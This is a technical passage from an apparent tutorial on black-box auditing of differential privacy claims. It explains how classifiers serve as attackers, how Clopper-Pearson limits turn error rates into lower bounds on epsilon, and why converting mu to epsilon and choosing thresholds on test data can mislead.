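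Another option is to estimate p and q themselves and divide. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with kernel density estimates, which are smoothed histograms. This works well for one or two numbers but becomes impractical for longer outputs. The convergence rate in *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* implies that halving the error for Laplace noise takes roughly 8 times as many runs when the output is one number, and about 4,000 times as many when it is ten. If the noise is approximately Gaussian with the same variance under both datasets, the auditor can use a simpler rule, because the best attacker then depends only on the two means (after rescaling by the variance). *Sequential Auditing* reports that this rule often remains powerful when the outputs are only roughly normal.

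*DP-Sniper* uses either logistic regression or a small neural network with two hidden layers as its classifier. A fixed rule then sets the threshold so that about 1% of the outputs from the other dataset exceed it. This prevents the program from choosing an event whose probability is too small to measure. In the running example, the threshold would be about 101.96. Around 7.4% of the outputs with the condition and 1% of those without it would exceed this number, which again implies an epsilon of 2. Bichsel and colleagues released code that lets users test their own mechanism by writing only the method that runs it.

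*Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* objects that *DP-Sniper*'s attack is near-optimal only if the chosen classifier can represent the true probabilities, and a black-box auditor can't know whether it can. This is a fair criticism of using *DP-Sniper* to estimate epsilon. It matters less for finding violations, because an unsuitable classifier can only make the program miss some.

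### Training, validation and test runs

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect the labelled runs and store each output in full, including any error messages.
2. Divide the runs at random into training, validation and test runs.
3. Convert each output into a list of numbers of fixed length, its *features*.
4. Train one or more classifiers on the training runs to predict the coin toss.
5. Use the validation runs to choose the features, the classifier and the threshold.
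6. Freeze the attacker by saving the code, the trained classifier and the threshold.
7. Apply the frozen attacker once to the test runs, and count its "value 1" answers separately for each dataset.

Only the counts from the last step go into the lower bound. Picking the threshold on the test runs inflates the result, because the best of many thresholds scores well partly by chance.

Suppose the auditor of the counting service collects 4,000 runs and uses 1,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. With a threshold of 101, the classifier should answer "has the condition" for about 500 of the 1,000 test runs with the condition and about 68 of the 1,000 without it. The classifier only has to learn that higher numbers point to the condition, so 1,000 training runs are more than it needs. For more complicated outputs, the attacker needs a larger share of the runs for training.

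The runs must also use fresh randomness. Some commercial systems derive their noise from a secret seed and the content of the query, so a repeated query always gets the same answer. An auditor who submits the same two files 1,000 times to such a system receives only two different outputs. The classifier memorises them and makes no errors, even on the test runs, but this doesn't refute a claim whose probabilities are over the choice of the seed. If repeated requests return identical answers, the auditor needs a new instance with a new seed for every run.

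### Choosing features

If the output is one number or a short list of numbers, the auditor can use those numbers directly as features. A separate column records errors, with a 1 for each run that failed. Discarding failed runs may remove the strongest evidence, because whether a run fails may depend on the target's value.

A released dataset needs more preparation, because it may contain thousands of rows in random order and most classifiers expect a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order. One solution is to count the rows that meet various conditions and use the counts as features. With three yes-or-no columns, a condition can require "yes" or "no" in each column or ignore it, so there are 27 possible conditions and the attacker can use them all. With 15 such columns, there are more than 14 million.

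Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022) select questions about the target in *TAPAS*, a toolbox for attacking synthetic data. They choose random subsets of the columns and compute, for each subset, the share of released rows that match the target on those columns. In an attribute swap, the promising subsets include the private column. For example, if one version of the target is a woman aged 70 to 79 with diabetes, one feature might be the share of released rows that have all three of those values.

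They compared these targeted questions with the summary statistics used in an earlier attack, such as histograms and correlations. The mechanism was the MST generator with a claimed epsilon of 10. Each input dataset contained 499 fixed background records from a census sample and one further record, either the target or a replacement. They trained the attacks on 1,000 synthetic datasets and tested them on 2,500 more, using 10% of these to choose the attack and the threshold. The targeted questions gave an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the summary statistics. (The AUC is the probability that the attacker gives a random output from one dataset a higher score than a random output from the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) One record in 500 makes little difference to statistics that describe the whole table, but the targeted questions focus on the rows that record is most likely to affect.

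The resulting 95% interval for epsilon was only 0.86 to 1.39. Houssiau and colleagues say this low result could be due to a loose privacy proof, an unfavourable pair of datasets or a suboptimal attack. Their experiment can't show which of these explanations applies, but the pair seems a likely cause because they drew it at random instead of designing it to reveal as much as possible.

TAPAS also includes attacks based on similarity. One attribute-inference attack completes the target's record with each possible value and checks which version is closest to a row in the synthetic data. Another trains a model on the synthetic data to predict the private column from the others, then applies it to the target. The toolbox randomises the target's private value so that ordinary correlations don't help this second attack.

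If the output is a trained model, the most common feature is its *loss* on the target record, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer. When the swapped attribute is the label, the auditor can compute the loss once for each label and use the difference. A model trained on the target with label 1 tends to have a lower loss for that label. In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022), Fred Lu and colleagues extended statistical audits to several kinds of model, including logistic regression, Naive Bayes and random forests. They planted manipulated training records to make the models easier to tell apart.

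### Searching for the questions by program

Some services answer questions about a dataset instead of releasing one, so the attacker must choose which questions to ask before getting any output to classify. *QuerySnout* searches automatically for both the questions and the rule that combines the answers.

Its strictest setting is the attribute swap, with a fair coin toss deciding whether the target's private value is "yes" or "no". The attacker knows the rest of the dataset. Each question counts the people who meet a set of conditions. For each of the target's five known attributes, a question can require the target's value, exclude it or ignore the attribute. The same three options apply to the private attribute, so there are 3^6 = 729 possible questions. An attack consists of 100 questions, with repeats allowed, which gives about 10^131 possible attacks.

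The program starts with 100 random attacks. It evaluates each one by sending its questions to 2,000 training copies of the system, training a logistic regression on the answers and measuring its accuracy on 1,000 validation copies. More accurate attacks are more likely to produce the next generation, in which the program copies some questions and changes conditions in others. After up to 200 generations, it measures the best attack's accuracy on 500 new copies. Copying questions was the most important change, probably because many known attacks use two nearly identical questions and subtract the answers, or repeat a question to average out the noise.

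This method beat attacks that experts had designed by hand. It was 97% to 99% accurate on three datasets against a simplified version of TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' system for census tables. TableBuilder's noise doesn't satisfy differential privacy, so this result didn't refute a differential privacy claim. *QuerySnout* also attacked a system that adds Laplace noise and divides a fixed epsilon among the questions. The best attack on that system uses the whole epsilon to ask one question, how many people match the target's known attributes and have the private value 0. It guesses 0 if the answer is above 0.5.

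At a total epsilon of 5 or 10, *QuerySnout* essentially matched this attack. At epsilon = 1, it was right in 64.2% of cases on a census dataset, compared with 68.6% for the best attack. Even the right question gives an accuracy of at most 52.4% when it has a tenth of that budget, so the program can't easily tell good questions from lucky ones. An auditor should try the obvious questions by hand before relying on a search, especially when the claimed epsilon is small.

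### The 2026 audit of MST and AIM

Ganev and colleagues showed that a carefully trained attacker can succeed at epsilon = 1, where earlier audits of MST had found nothing. MST and the related generator AIM select some columns or combinations of columns, count how often each value or combination of values occurs, add noise to the counts and generate a dataset that fits the noisy counts. The audit tested a claim of epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.01 on the pair of datasets from the previous section, which are ten records [0, 0, 0] with and without an additional record [1, 1, 1].

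The auditors trained 10,000 generators, 5,000 on each dataset. Each generator produced 50 synthetic rows. The attacker was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its features were the answers to all possible counting questions about the synthetic rows and the noisy counts from inside the generator. The auditors trained it on 4,000 outputs, used another 2,000 to find the threshold with the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, and kept the remaining 4,000 for the final test.

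The attack gave a lower bound on mu of about 0.43, compared with 0.45 from the theory. At a mu of 0.45, even the best attacker guesses correctly only 59% of the time, so the attack was close to the limit even though it was wrong in about four cases out of ten.

Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about black-box attribute swaps:

- It varied membership, not an attribute. The additional record changes three counts by 1, while a swap in one column changes two. With the same noise, the swap would allow a mu of only 0.45 × √(2/3), or about 0.37.
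- The main experiment restricted both generators to counts for single columns. They normally also choose which combinations of columns to count, and this choice uses part of the privacy budget. With the restriction, MST and AIM become the same model.
- The attacker saw the generator's internal noisy counts, so it combined black-box and white-box features.
- The bound is Bayesian. It contains a stated share of the probability given the test results, but this doesn't guarantee that the method would be right equally often in repeated audits.

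The theoretical value of 0.45 comes from the software's internal accounting, which is stricter than the claim requires. Converting epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.01 directly would allow a mu of about 0.53. With about 2,000 test outputs per dataset, the standard error of mu is around 0.04, so a conventional 90% lower bound would typically be near 0.40 even for a perfect attacker. The small gap is therefore partly due to luck or to the Bayesian method.

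The auditors then changed one part of the procedure at a time: the rule for the threshold, the method for computing the bound, the number of background records, the classifier and the information available to the attacker. They also estimated mu directly from a single noisy count. None of these alternatives gave a higher bound than the original configuration.

The appendix is more relevant to outsiders. Its generators also counted combinations of two or three columns, which the auditors still fixed in advance. An attacker given only the synthetic data reached a mu of about 0.43 with combinations of two columns. With combinations of three columns, the attacker with access to the internal counts reached 0.44. Dividing the same budget among more counts made each count noisier but didn't weaken the audit. An outsider can therefore come close to the proven limit without seeing inside the generator,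 at least for a tiny dataset and a fixed choice of columns.

### Signs of a failing attacker

When the attacker does badly on the test runs, the mechanism may be private or the attack may be poor. The training and validation results help distinguish these cases.

If accuracy is high on the training runs and close to 50% on the validation runs, the classifier has memorised noise and needs more runs, fewer features or a simpler model. A search over many attacks can also overfit the validation runs. *QuerySnout* initially selected attacks that had done well on the validation runs by chance, so it now scores each attack by the lower of its training and validation accuracies.

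If accuracy is close to 50% on both, the features may not contain the relevant information. The auditor can test the attack by running it at a very high epsilon, if the service offers one, or on a home-made version with little noise. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real service is not evidence of privacy.

The opposite check is to train the attacker on two sets of outputs from the same dataset, where it should do no better than chance. If it does better, something other than the target's value distinguishes the two sets, such as the date of the runs or the order of the files. Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) included a check of this kind in *Picture the Epsilon*, a benchmark with known epsilons. When the true epsilon was 0, converting the attacker's best threshold into an epsilon without a separate test set gave infinity in 62% of 1,440 cases. None of these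 attackers separated the outputs perfectly. The estimates were infinite because one kind of error happened not to occur at the chosen threshold.

The lower bound can be zero when there are too few test outputs, even if the attacker makes no mistakes. In an experiment on face generators, Zareian Jahromi and colleagues computed 40 bounds that had to hold simultaneously. With this requirement, a perfect score gave a lower bound of 0 with 10 test outputs per class, 0.45 with 15 and 1.28 with 30.

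The form of the classifier matters too. Their benchmark added noise to lists of 512 numbers and used logistic regression as the attacker. For Gaussian noise and an epsilon of 16, the chance of a positive lower bound rose from 0 with 30 outputs per class to 63% with 100 and 100% with 300. For Laplace noise, the chance with 100 outputs per class was only 21%, even at an epsilon of 64. Logistic regression probably does worse here because it computes a weighted sum of the numbers, which is the best attack on Gaussian noise but not on Laplace noise.

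Unstable thresholds are harder to notice because their validation results look excellent. Suppose the auditor of the counting service chooses the threshold with the highest estimated epsilon on 1,000 validation runs per file. At a threshold of 104, there is about a 60% chance of seeing at least one true positive and no false positives, which makes the estimate infinite. The auditor would then choose this threshold, find one or two positives in the test runs, and get a lower bound of zero, even though the service leaks twice as much as claimed.

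Ganev and colleagues found that the threshold can also be too low. When they chose the threshold with the highest estimated mu, the attacker sometimes answered "in the data" almost every time. The false-positive rate was then very high and the bound fell to zero, which they believe also happened in the earlier audits of MST. Maximising the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates avoids both extremes. With Gaussian noise this loses little, because every threshold of the best attacker implies the same mu. With Laplace noise it can lose more. In the running example it would select 100.5, where the implied epsilon is 1.49 instead of 2. Setting a minimum false-positive rate, as in *DP-Sniper*, keeps the implied epsilon at 2 but leaves fewer positive answers to count.

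## Converting the attacker's error rates into a lower bound on epsilon

With a threshold of 101, the frozen attacker in the running example typically produces 500 true positives and 68 false positives from 1,000 test runs on each file. To calculate a lower bound on epsilon, the auditor needs only the claimed delta, the number of runs and these two counts.

### The formula

A differentially private mechanism must satisfy TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Subtracting δ, dividing by the false-positive rate and taking logarithms gives

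ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The definition also applies to the outputs for which the attacker answers "value 0", with the two datasets swapped. Write TNR = 1 − FPR for the true-negative rate and FNR = 1 − TPR for the false-negative rate. Then TNR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ, and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ) / FNR)

Both inequalities hold for every attacker, so the auditor can use whichever gives the larger lower bound. With a threshold of 101 and delta = 0, the "value 1" answers give ln(0.5 / 0.0677) = 2.00 and the "value 0" answers give ln(0.932 / 0.5) = 0.62. With a threshold of 100, the "value 0" answers give 2.00 and the "value 1" answers give 0.62. The attacker then answers "value 0" only for counts below 100, which are 7.39 times as likely if the person does not have the condition as if they do.

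*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes the error rates consistent with a claim as a *privacy region* with four such boundaries. The two not covered above concern attackers that are wrong more often than right. If the validation runs show that an attacker does worse than chance, the auditor can reverse its answers and use the two formulas above.

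### Allowing for chance

The formulas need the attacker's true error rates, but the auditor only has estimates, and a single lucky guess can make the estimated epsilon infinite. In an example from *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), an attacker is run N times on each dataset and answers "value 1" only once, correctly. One more run on each dataset could add a false positive and a false negative. The true-positive and false-positive rates would then both be 1/(N + 1), leaving no evidence of a leak.

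To avoid this, the auditor replaces the true-positive rate with the lowest value plausible given the data, and the false-positive rate with the highest. These values are usually Clopper-Pearson limits (1934). In 1,000 runs, a count of 68 or fewer false positives would be common if the true rate were 7%, but would almost never happen if it were 10%. The upper limit is 8.5%, the rate at which the probability of 68 or fewer falls to a chosen small value, here 2.5%. Similarly, the lower limit for 500 true positives is 46.9%, the rate at which 500 or more would happen in 2.5% of audits.

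For k "value 1" answers in n runs and an error probability a, the lower limit L and the upper limit U solve

Pr[Bin(n, L) ≥ k] = a and Pr[Bin(n, U) ≤ k] = a

where Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. Statistical software usually calculates the limits from the Beta distribution:

L = B(a; k, n − k + 1) and U = B(1 − a; k + 1, n − k)

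Here B(q; x, y) is the value below which a Beta(x, y) variable falls with probability q. If k = 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k = n, the upper limit is 1.

An auditor who wants 95% confidence divides the 5% error probability between the two rates. Each limit is then wrong in at most 2.5% of audits, so at least one of them is wrong in at most 5%. The lower bound is

ε_L = max{0, ln((TPR_L − δ) / FPR_U), ln((TNR_L − δ) / FNR_U)}

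where the subscripts L and U stand for the lower and upper limits. If TPR_L − δ or TNR_L − δ is zero or negative, the auditor leaves out the corresponding logarithm.

The two formulas need only two separate limits, FPR_U and TPR_L, because TNR_L = 1 − FPR_U and FNR_U = 1 − TPR_L. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) divides the error probability among all four, so its bounds are valid but slightly lower than they need to be.

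*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out a similar loss in earlier audits, which used two-sided confidence intervals although only one end of each interval affects the bound. An auditor who allots 2.5% to each rate and computes a two-sided interval leaves only 1.25% for the end that affects the bound. In the running example, this reduces the bound from 1.70 to 1.66. One-sided limits, as in *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026), avoid the loss.

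The true epsilon is a fixed number, but the lower bound varies from audit to audit. "95% confidence" means that at least 95% of the bounds from repeated audits will be no higher than the true value, as Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*. A sound mechanism therefore has at most a 5% chance of failing the audit. This holds for any number of runs, because the Clopper-Pearson method uses the exact binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. But it requires independent runs and a threshold that the auditor fixed before looking at the test results.

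### The running example

The table gives typical results for the faulty service, which adds noise of scale 0.5, and for a correct version with noise of scale 1. The threshold is 101 throughout, and the claim is epsilon = 1 with delta = 0.

| Service | Runs per dataset | True positives | False positives | TPR_L | FPR_U | Bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 1,000 | 500 | 68 | 46.9% | 8.5% | 1.70 |
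| Faulty | 100 | 50 | 7 | 39.8% | 13.9% | 1.05 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 500 | 184 | 46.9% | 20.9% | 0.81 |

With 1,000 runs per dataset, the audit refutes the claim by a comfortable margin. The bound would vary across audits with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so it would almost never fall below 1.

With 100 runs per dataset, the typical result also refutes the claim, but only barely, since one more false positive would lower the bound to 0.97. About six in ten audits of this size would detect the fault, even though the service leaks twice as much as the vendor claims.

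The correct service has a true epsilon of exactly 1, and the audit gives a lower bound of 0.81. This result is inconclusive because it would also be typical for a service with a true epsilon of, say, 1.1, which would violate the claim. More runs would bring the bound closer to the true value.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Papers on attacks often report only the share of correct guesses. If the two datasets are equally likely, this accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. Adding the two inequalities from the definition gives

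accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (1 + e^ε), or ε ≥ ln((accuracy − δ) / (1 − accuracy))

A claim of epsilon = 1 and delta = 0 therefore allows an accuracy of at most 73.1%.

On the faulty service, the most accurate threshold, 100.5, gives 81.6% correct guesses. This accuracy refutes the claim but implies an epsilon of only 1.49, even with unlimited runs. With 1,000 runs per dataset, the limits for the separate rates reduce the bound to about 1.33. The threshold of 101 gives a bound of 1.70 from the same number of runs, although only 71.6% of the attacker's guesses are correct. An auditor who knew only the 71.6% figure would get 0.93 from the formula and miss the violation.

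An accuracy test can miss smaller violations, no matter how many runs it uses. For example, with Laplace noise and a true epsilon of 1.2, the best possible accuracy is 72.6%, which is below the 73.1% that a claimed epsilon of 1 permits.

### How the number of runs limits the bound

Even an attacker that never makes a mistake can't prove an arbitrarily large epsilon. Consider a program that returns an error message for one dataset and never for the other. After n runs on each, the attacker has n true positives and no false positives. At 95% confidence, the limits are

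TPR_L = 0.025^(1/n) and FPR_U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Runs per dataset | Highest possible bound on epsilon |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |

The bound is approximately ln(n / 3.7), so ten times as many runs raise it by only 2.3. A perfect attacker needs 12 runs per dataset to refute a claim of epsilon = 1, but about 81,000 to refute a claim of epsilon = 10. An auditor can calculate the number of runs needed before paying for any. With 1,000 runs per dataset, for example, this kind of audit cannot refute a claim of epsilon = 8, however much the service leaks.

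Small counts lower the bound further, and more runs help only if they produce more positive answers. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, consider an attacker with 11 true positives and 1 false positive. The measured rates imply an epsilon of ln 11, or 2.4. But when n, the number of runs per dataset, is large, the lower limit for the true-positive rate is about 5.5/n and the upper limit for the false-positive rate is about 5.6/n. The bound is therefore zero, whether the 12 positive answers come from 1,000 runs per dataset or 100,000.

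### What delta does to rare events

If the claim includes a positive delta, the auditor subtracts it from the true-positive rate. This has little effect when the true-positive rate is much larger than delta, but it can remove the whole bound when the two are close. The next table shows the epsilon implied by the attacker's exact error rates against the faulty service, before allowing for chance.

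| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | δ = 0 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50.0% | 6.77% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 102 | 6.77% | 0.92% | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| 104 | 0.124% | 0.017% | 2.00 | 0.36 | none |

With a threshold of 104, the attacker answers "value 1" less than 1% of the time. The privacy claim, with delta = 0.01, allows the mechanism to break the epsilon limit more often than that, so these answers don't give a useful lower bound on epsilon.

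The auditor can also keep epsilon at its claimed value and bound delta instead. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) compares audit results with a claim in both ways. Rearranging the definition gives δ ≥ TPR_L − e^ε · FPR_U. In the running example with 1,000 runs per dataset, this is 0.469 − 2.718 × 0.0854, or about 0.24. To be consistent with epsilon = 1, the faulty service would need a delta of at least 0.24, which no vendor would offer. The bound on delta is useful if the vendor insists that a violation is within what delta allows.

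With Laplace noise, common outputs already reveal the full epsilon, so a small delta makes little difference. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio keeps growing as the published number moves further into the tail, and the outputs that determine epsilon have probabilities about as small as delta. For epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.00001, the best threshold produces a true positive only about once in 6,000 runs, so the direct formula would need a very large number of runs to get close to the true epsilon.

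### The trade-off curve and mu

A single pair of error rates shows how one attacker performs at one threshold. The *trade-off curve* gives, for every false-positive rate, the lowest false-negative rate that any attacker can reach. A claim of (ε, δ) requires this curve to stay on or above

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}

where α is the false-positive rate. If an attacker's true error rates lie below f, the claim is false.

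Mechanisms that satisfy the same claim can have different curves. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) gives the curves for Laplace and Gaussian noise. The Laplace curve for a count with sensitivity 1 equals f when the false-positive rate is at most e^(−ε)/2 or at 1/2 or above. Between these values it lies above f, so no attacker can reach the limit there. The audit therefore recovers the faulty service's full epsilon at a threshold of 101, where the false-positive rate is exactly e^(−2)/2, but not at 100.5.

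For Gaussian noise, the curve is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function, and μ is the distance between the two bell curves of Gaussian differential privacy, measured in standard deviations. Solving for mu and inserting the confidence limits gives the lower bound

μ_L = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR_U) − Φ⁻¹(FNR_U)

If the true curve is Gaussian, an auditor can convert mu into epsilon with

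δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

by inserting the measured μ_L and the claimed delta and solving for epsilon numerically.

This conversion can increase the bound considerably. In the audit of MST and AIM by Ganev and colleagues, mu was about 0.43 and delta was 0.01, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.75. An attacker with this mu and a threshold midway between the two bell curves has a true-positive rate of 58.5% and a false-positive rate of 41.5%. The direct formula would give an epsilon of only 0.33 for these rates. The conversion was valid in that audit because the auditors had restricted the generators to Gaussian noise.

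Nasr and colleagues introduced mu into the auditing of private machine learning for this reason. In their test of DP-SGD with full access to the training process, converting from mu gave a tight estimate with 1,000 observations, while the direct formula needed 100 million. They compare this to estimating the mean and variance of data known to be Gaussian, where a few samples are enough to infer how often extreme values occur, even if none has occurred yet. But the smaller sample is enough only if the auditor knows the shape of the distribution. An outside auditor can't use their approach, which they describe as "opening the black box".

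### Why a black-box auditor cannot turn mu into epsilon

A mechanism satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with a given μ exactly when it satisfies the whole family of (ε, δ(ε)) claims in the conversion formula. Error rates below the curve G_μ therefore prove that at least one claim in the family is false, but not which one. The conversion assumes that the false claim is the one with the vendor's delta, which follows only if the true curve has a Gaussian shape.

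The assumption does not hold for the correct version of the counting service, which uses Laplace noise of scale 1 and satisfies epsilon = 1. At the midpoint threshold, both error rates are 30.3%, which gives a mu of 1.03. For delta = 0.00001, the formula converts this to an epsilon of about 4.5. An auditor who relied on this result would wrongly conclude that the service's epsilon is more than four times the claimed value. For delta = 0, the result would be infinite, because no amount of Gaussian noise satisfies a claim with delta = 0.

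An auditor can look for departures from a Gaussian curve by calculating mu at several thresholds. A Gaussian curve would give the same mu at every threshold, apart from sampling error. For the faulty counting service, mu is 1.80 at a threshold of 100.5, 1.49 at 101 and 0.56 at 104. These differences rule out a Gaussian curve. Similar values wouldn't prove that the curve is Gaussian, because a small delta concerns rare outputs that the auditor may never have seen.

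A vendor's statement that the service uses Gaussian noise also isn't enough to assume a Gaussian trade-off curve. Modi and colleagues construct a mechanism that uses a dataset's only record with probability one half and then adds Gaussian noise. The output follows a Gaussian distribution centred on 0 if the record is absent from the data, and an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on 0 and 1 if it is present. A Gaussian trade-off curve would give the same mu at every threshold, but here mu is about 0.26, 0.50 and 0.74 at thresholds of −2, 0.5 and 3. Private training commonly uses random subsampling of this kind. The same mixture can arise when a mechanism performs several Gaussian steps and releases only the last result, which is all that a black-box auditor normally sees.

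Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Dorseuil and colleagues prefer to audit DP-SGD through mu because the bounds are tighter, and they consider the Gaussian curve a good approximation for DP-SGD. Modi and colleagues treat the conversion as a heuristic unless the curve is actually Gaussian, and report results with and without it. Their stricter view is right for a proprietary service, because the auditor has no basis for assuming the curve is close to Gaussian. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* notes that some published audits described as black-box still assume a known output distribution, so the label alone doesn't show that an audit avoids such assumptions.

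An auditor who doesn't know the mechanism can still use μ. If the vendor states its claim as a value of μ, the auditor can test it directly from the error rates. In the running example with 1,000 runs per dataset and a threshold of 101, μ_L is 1.29, which would refute a claim of μ = 1.

There is also a safe way to compare mu with a claim that has delta = 0. *Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) proves that every such mechanism satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with

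μ = 2 · Φ⁻¹(e^ε / (1 + e^ε))

For epsilon = 1 this is 1.23, so a μ_L of 1.29 refutes the claim. Converting 1.29 back to epsilon gives a lower bound of only 1.05, while the direct formula gives 1.70. A black-box auditor who wants a bound on epsilon should therefore calculate it directly.

Developers can do more than outsiders because they know the mechanism. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) takes the trade-off curve that accounting software calculates for a training method and finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never rises above it. That μ is a valid claim even if the method's own curve is not exactly Gaussian. An outsider can then test the claim with μ_L.

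### Estimating the whole curve from outputs

An auditor can estimate the trade-off curve without assuming its shape by varying the classifier's threshold. Each threshold gives a pair of error rates, which is a point on or above the true curve. Cebere and colleagues use these points for components of a program that their grey-box tool can't check step by step. For each epsilon, they compute delta as the largest value of TPR − e^ε · FPR among the points. Without confidence limits, this delta is only an estimate, and it tends to be too high because it is the largest of many noisy values.

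Askin and colleagues estimate the curve by fitting a smoothed histogram to the outputs for each dataset and calculating the error rates of a likelihood-ratio test at 1,000 thresholds between 0 and 15. They shift the threshold slightly at random to avoid a technical problem with outputs whose likelihood ratio exactly equals the threshold. As the number of runs grows, the estimated curve approaches the true one everywhere. With 100,000 runs, the calculation took about half a minute on an ordinary laptop for Gaussian or Laplace noise.

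To test a claim, they find the threshold at which the estimated curve lies furthest below the claimed one. They then use their nearest-neighbour classifier to estimate the two error rates at that threshold, and draw a square around the result that should contain the best attacker's error rates. If the whole square lies below the claimed curve, they report a violation. The method detected the violation in one test where the true mu was 1 and the claimed mu was 0.5.

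The square is wide for the number of runs it requires. With a million runs, 95% confidence and a single number as the output, their formula gives a margin of about 0.07 on each side. By comparison, the Clopper-Pearson limit for 500 true positives in 1,000 runs is 0.03 below the measured rate. Their margin is wider because it must also cover the gap between the trained classifier and the best possible attacker, which an auditor who only wants to refute a claim can ignore. Their guarantee against false alarms also holds only in the limit of infinitely many runs, so it doesn't fix the error rate for a given number of runs.

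Shi and Ma provide a guarantee for any number of runs. Their method applies to outputs that are single numbers. (For more complicated outputs, an auditor could use the score of a classifier trained on separate runs.) They sort the n outputs from each dataset, use each output from one dataset as a threshold, and count how many outputs from the other lie on either side. Then they widen both error rates by

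√(ln(4n / a) / (2n))

where a is the permitted probability of a false alarm. This margin is large enough to hold for all the thresholds at once, so the auditor doesn't have to choose one in advance.

For 1,000 runs per dataset and a = 5%, the margin is 0.075. On typical outputs of the faulty counting service, Shi and Ma's test would refute any claimed epsilon up to about 1.2. The Clopper-Pearson method gave a lower bound of 1.70 with the same number of test runs, but it needed a good threshold from earlier runs. Shi and Ma's test suits an auditor who expects a large violation and has no spare runs for choosing a threshold.

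With a slightly larger margin, they connect the resulting points to form an upper limit for the whole curve. A matching lower limit would show how private the mechanism is for this pair of datasets, but they prove that no informative one exists without further assumptions. Suppose one dataset gives outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other gives outputs spread evenly over 1,000 intervals chosen at random from a million equal ones in that range. After ten runs on each dataset, the two sets of outputs would look alike to any auditor who doesn't know the intervals, even though an attacker who knows them could tell the datasets apart almost perfectly.

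They obtain a lower limit by assuming that the likelihood ratio only rises, or only falls, as the output increases. Laplace noise of fixed scale and Gaussian noise of fixed variance both meet this condition. An auditor without the code has to take the condition on trust, as with the Gaussian shape behind mu. But the upper limit doesn't depend on it, and an upper limit that falls below the claimed curve at any point is enough to refute the claim.

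## Keeping the confidence level valid

A 95% lower bound exceeds the true epsilon in at most 5% of repeated audits, but only if the auditor chose the attacker, the threshold, the pair of datasets and the number of runs without looking at the test runs.

If the auditor of the counting service tries 50 thresholds on the test runs and reports the highest bound, that bound isn't valid, even though each would be valid on its own. The highest bound tends to come from a threshold where the attacker did well by chance. This *selection bias* also arises when the auditor uses the same runs to choose the best attacker or the best pair of datasets and to compute the bound.

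### How much selection inflates a bound

Dorseuil and colleagues measured the effect on simulated audits, where they knew the true answer. They drew the attacker's scores from two bell curves whose means differed by mu, between 0.5 and 4, and used 100, 1,000 or 10,000 runs per dataset in each audit. They repeated each combination of mu and run count 10,000 times and reported the bound from the best threshold at a nominal 95% confidence level.

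The bound exceeded the true mu in at most 3.3% of audits with 100 runs per dataset, up to 9.0% with 1,000 runs, and between 13.4% and 19.4% with 10,000 runs. More runs bring the bound closer to the true mu, which leaves a smaller safety margin, and they also give the auditor more distinct thresholds to choose from.

Small audits failed less than 5% of the time because the method is conservative. An auditor who fixes the threshold in advance allows 2.5% for each of the two error rates, but a large sampling error in one rate is usually not enough to push the bound above the true value. If both rates have the same standard error, the combined deviation has to reach 2.77 standard errors, which happens in 0.28% of audits. In the simulations, a fixed threshold failed in at most 0.29% of audits. This margin can offset some selection bias, but an auditor can't rely on it.

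Dorseuil and colleagues then re-ran six published audits of private training. In five of them, the best threshold, or the best number of guesses, was chosen using the same scores that were used to compute the bound, and three of those papers acknowledged the problem. Two of the five, one by Steinke and colleagues and one by Mahloujifar and colleagues, plant thousands of target records in a single training run. Another, by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, attacks models whose intermediate states are hidden. The table gives bounds on epsilon averaged over 16 repetitions, first with each paper's own method and then with the best valid one.

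| Audit | Proven epsilon of 1 | Highest proven epsilon tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 0.54 → 0.04 | 14.08 → 11.95 (of 16) |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 0.63 → 0.16 | 9.14 → 8.06 (of 10) |
| Steinke and colleagues | 0.55 → 0.36 | 3.57 → 3.09 (of 8) |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 0.70 → 0.47 | 5.18 → 4.39 (of 8) |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | 0.72 → 0.49 | 20.02 → 18.94 (of 24) |
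| Jagielski and colleagues (already valid) | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.94 → 1.10 (of 8) |

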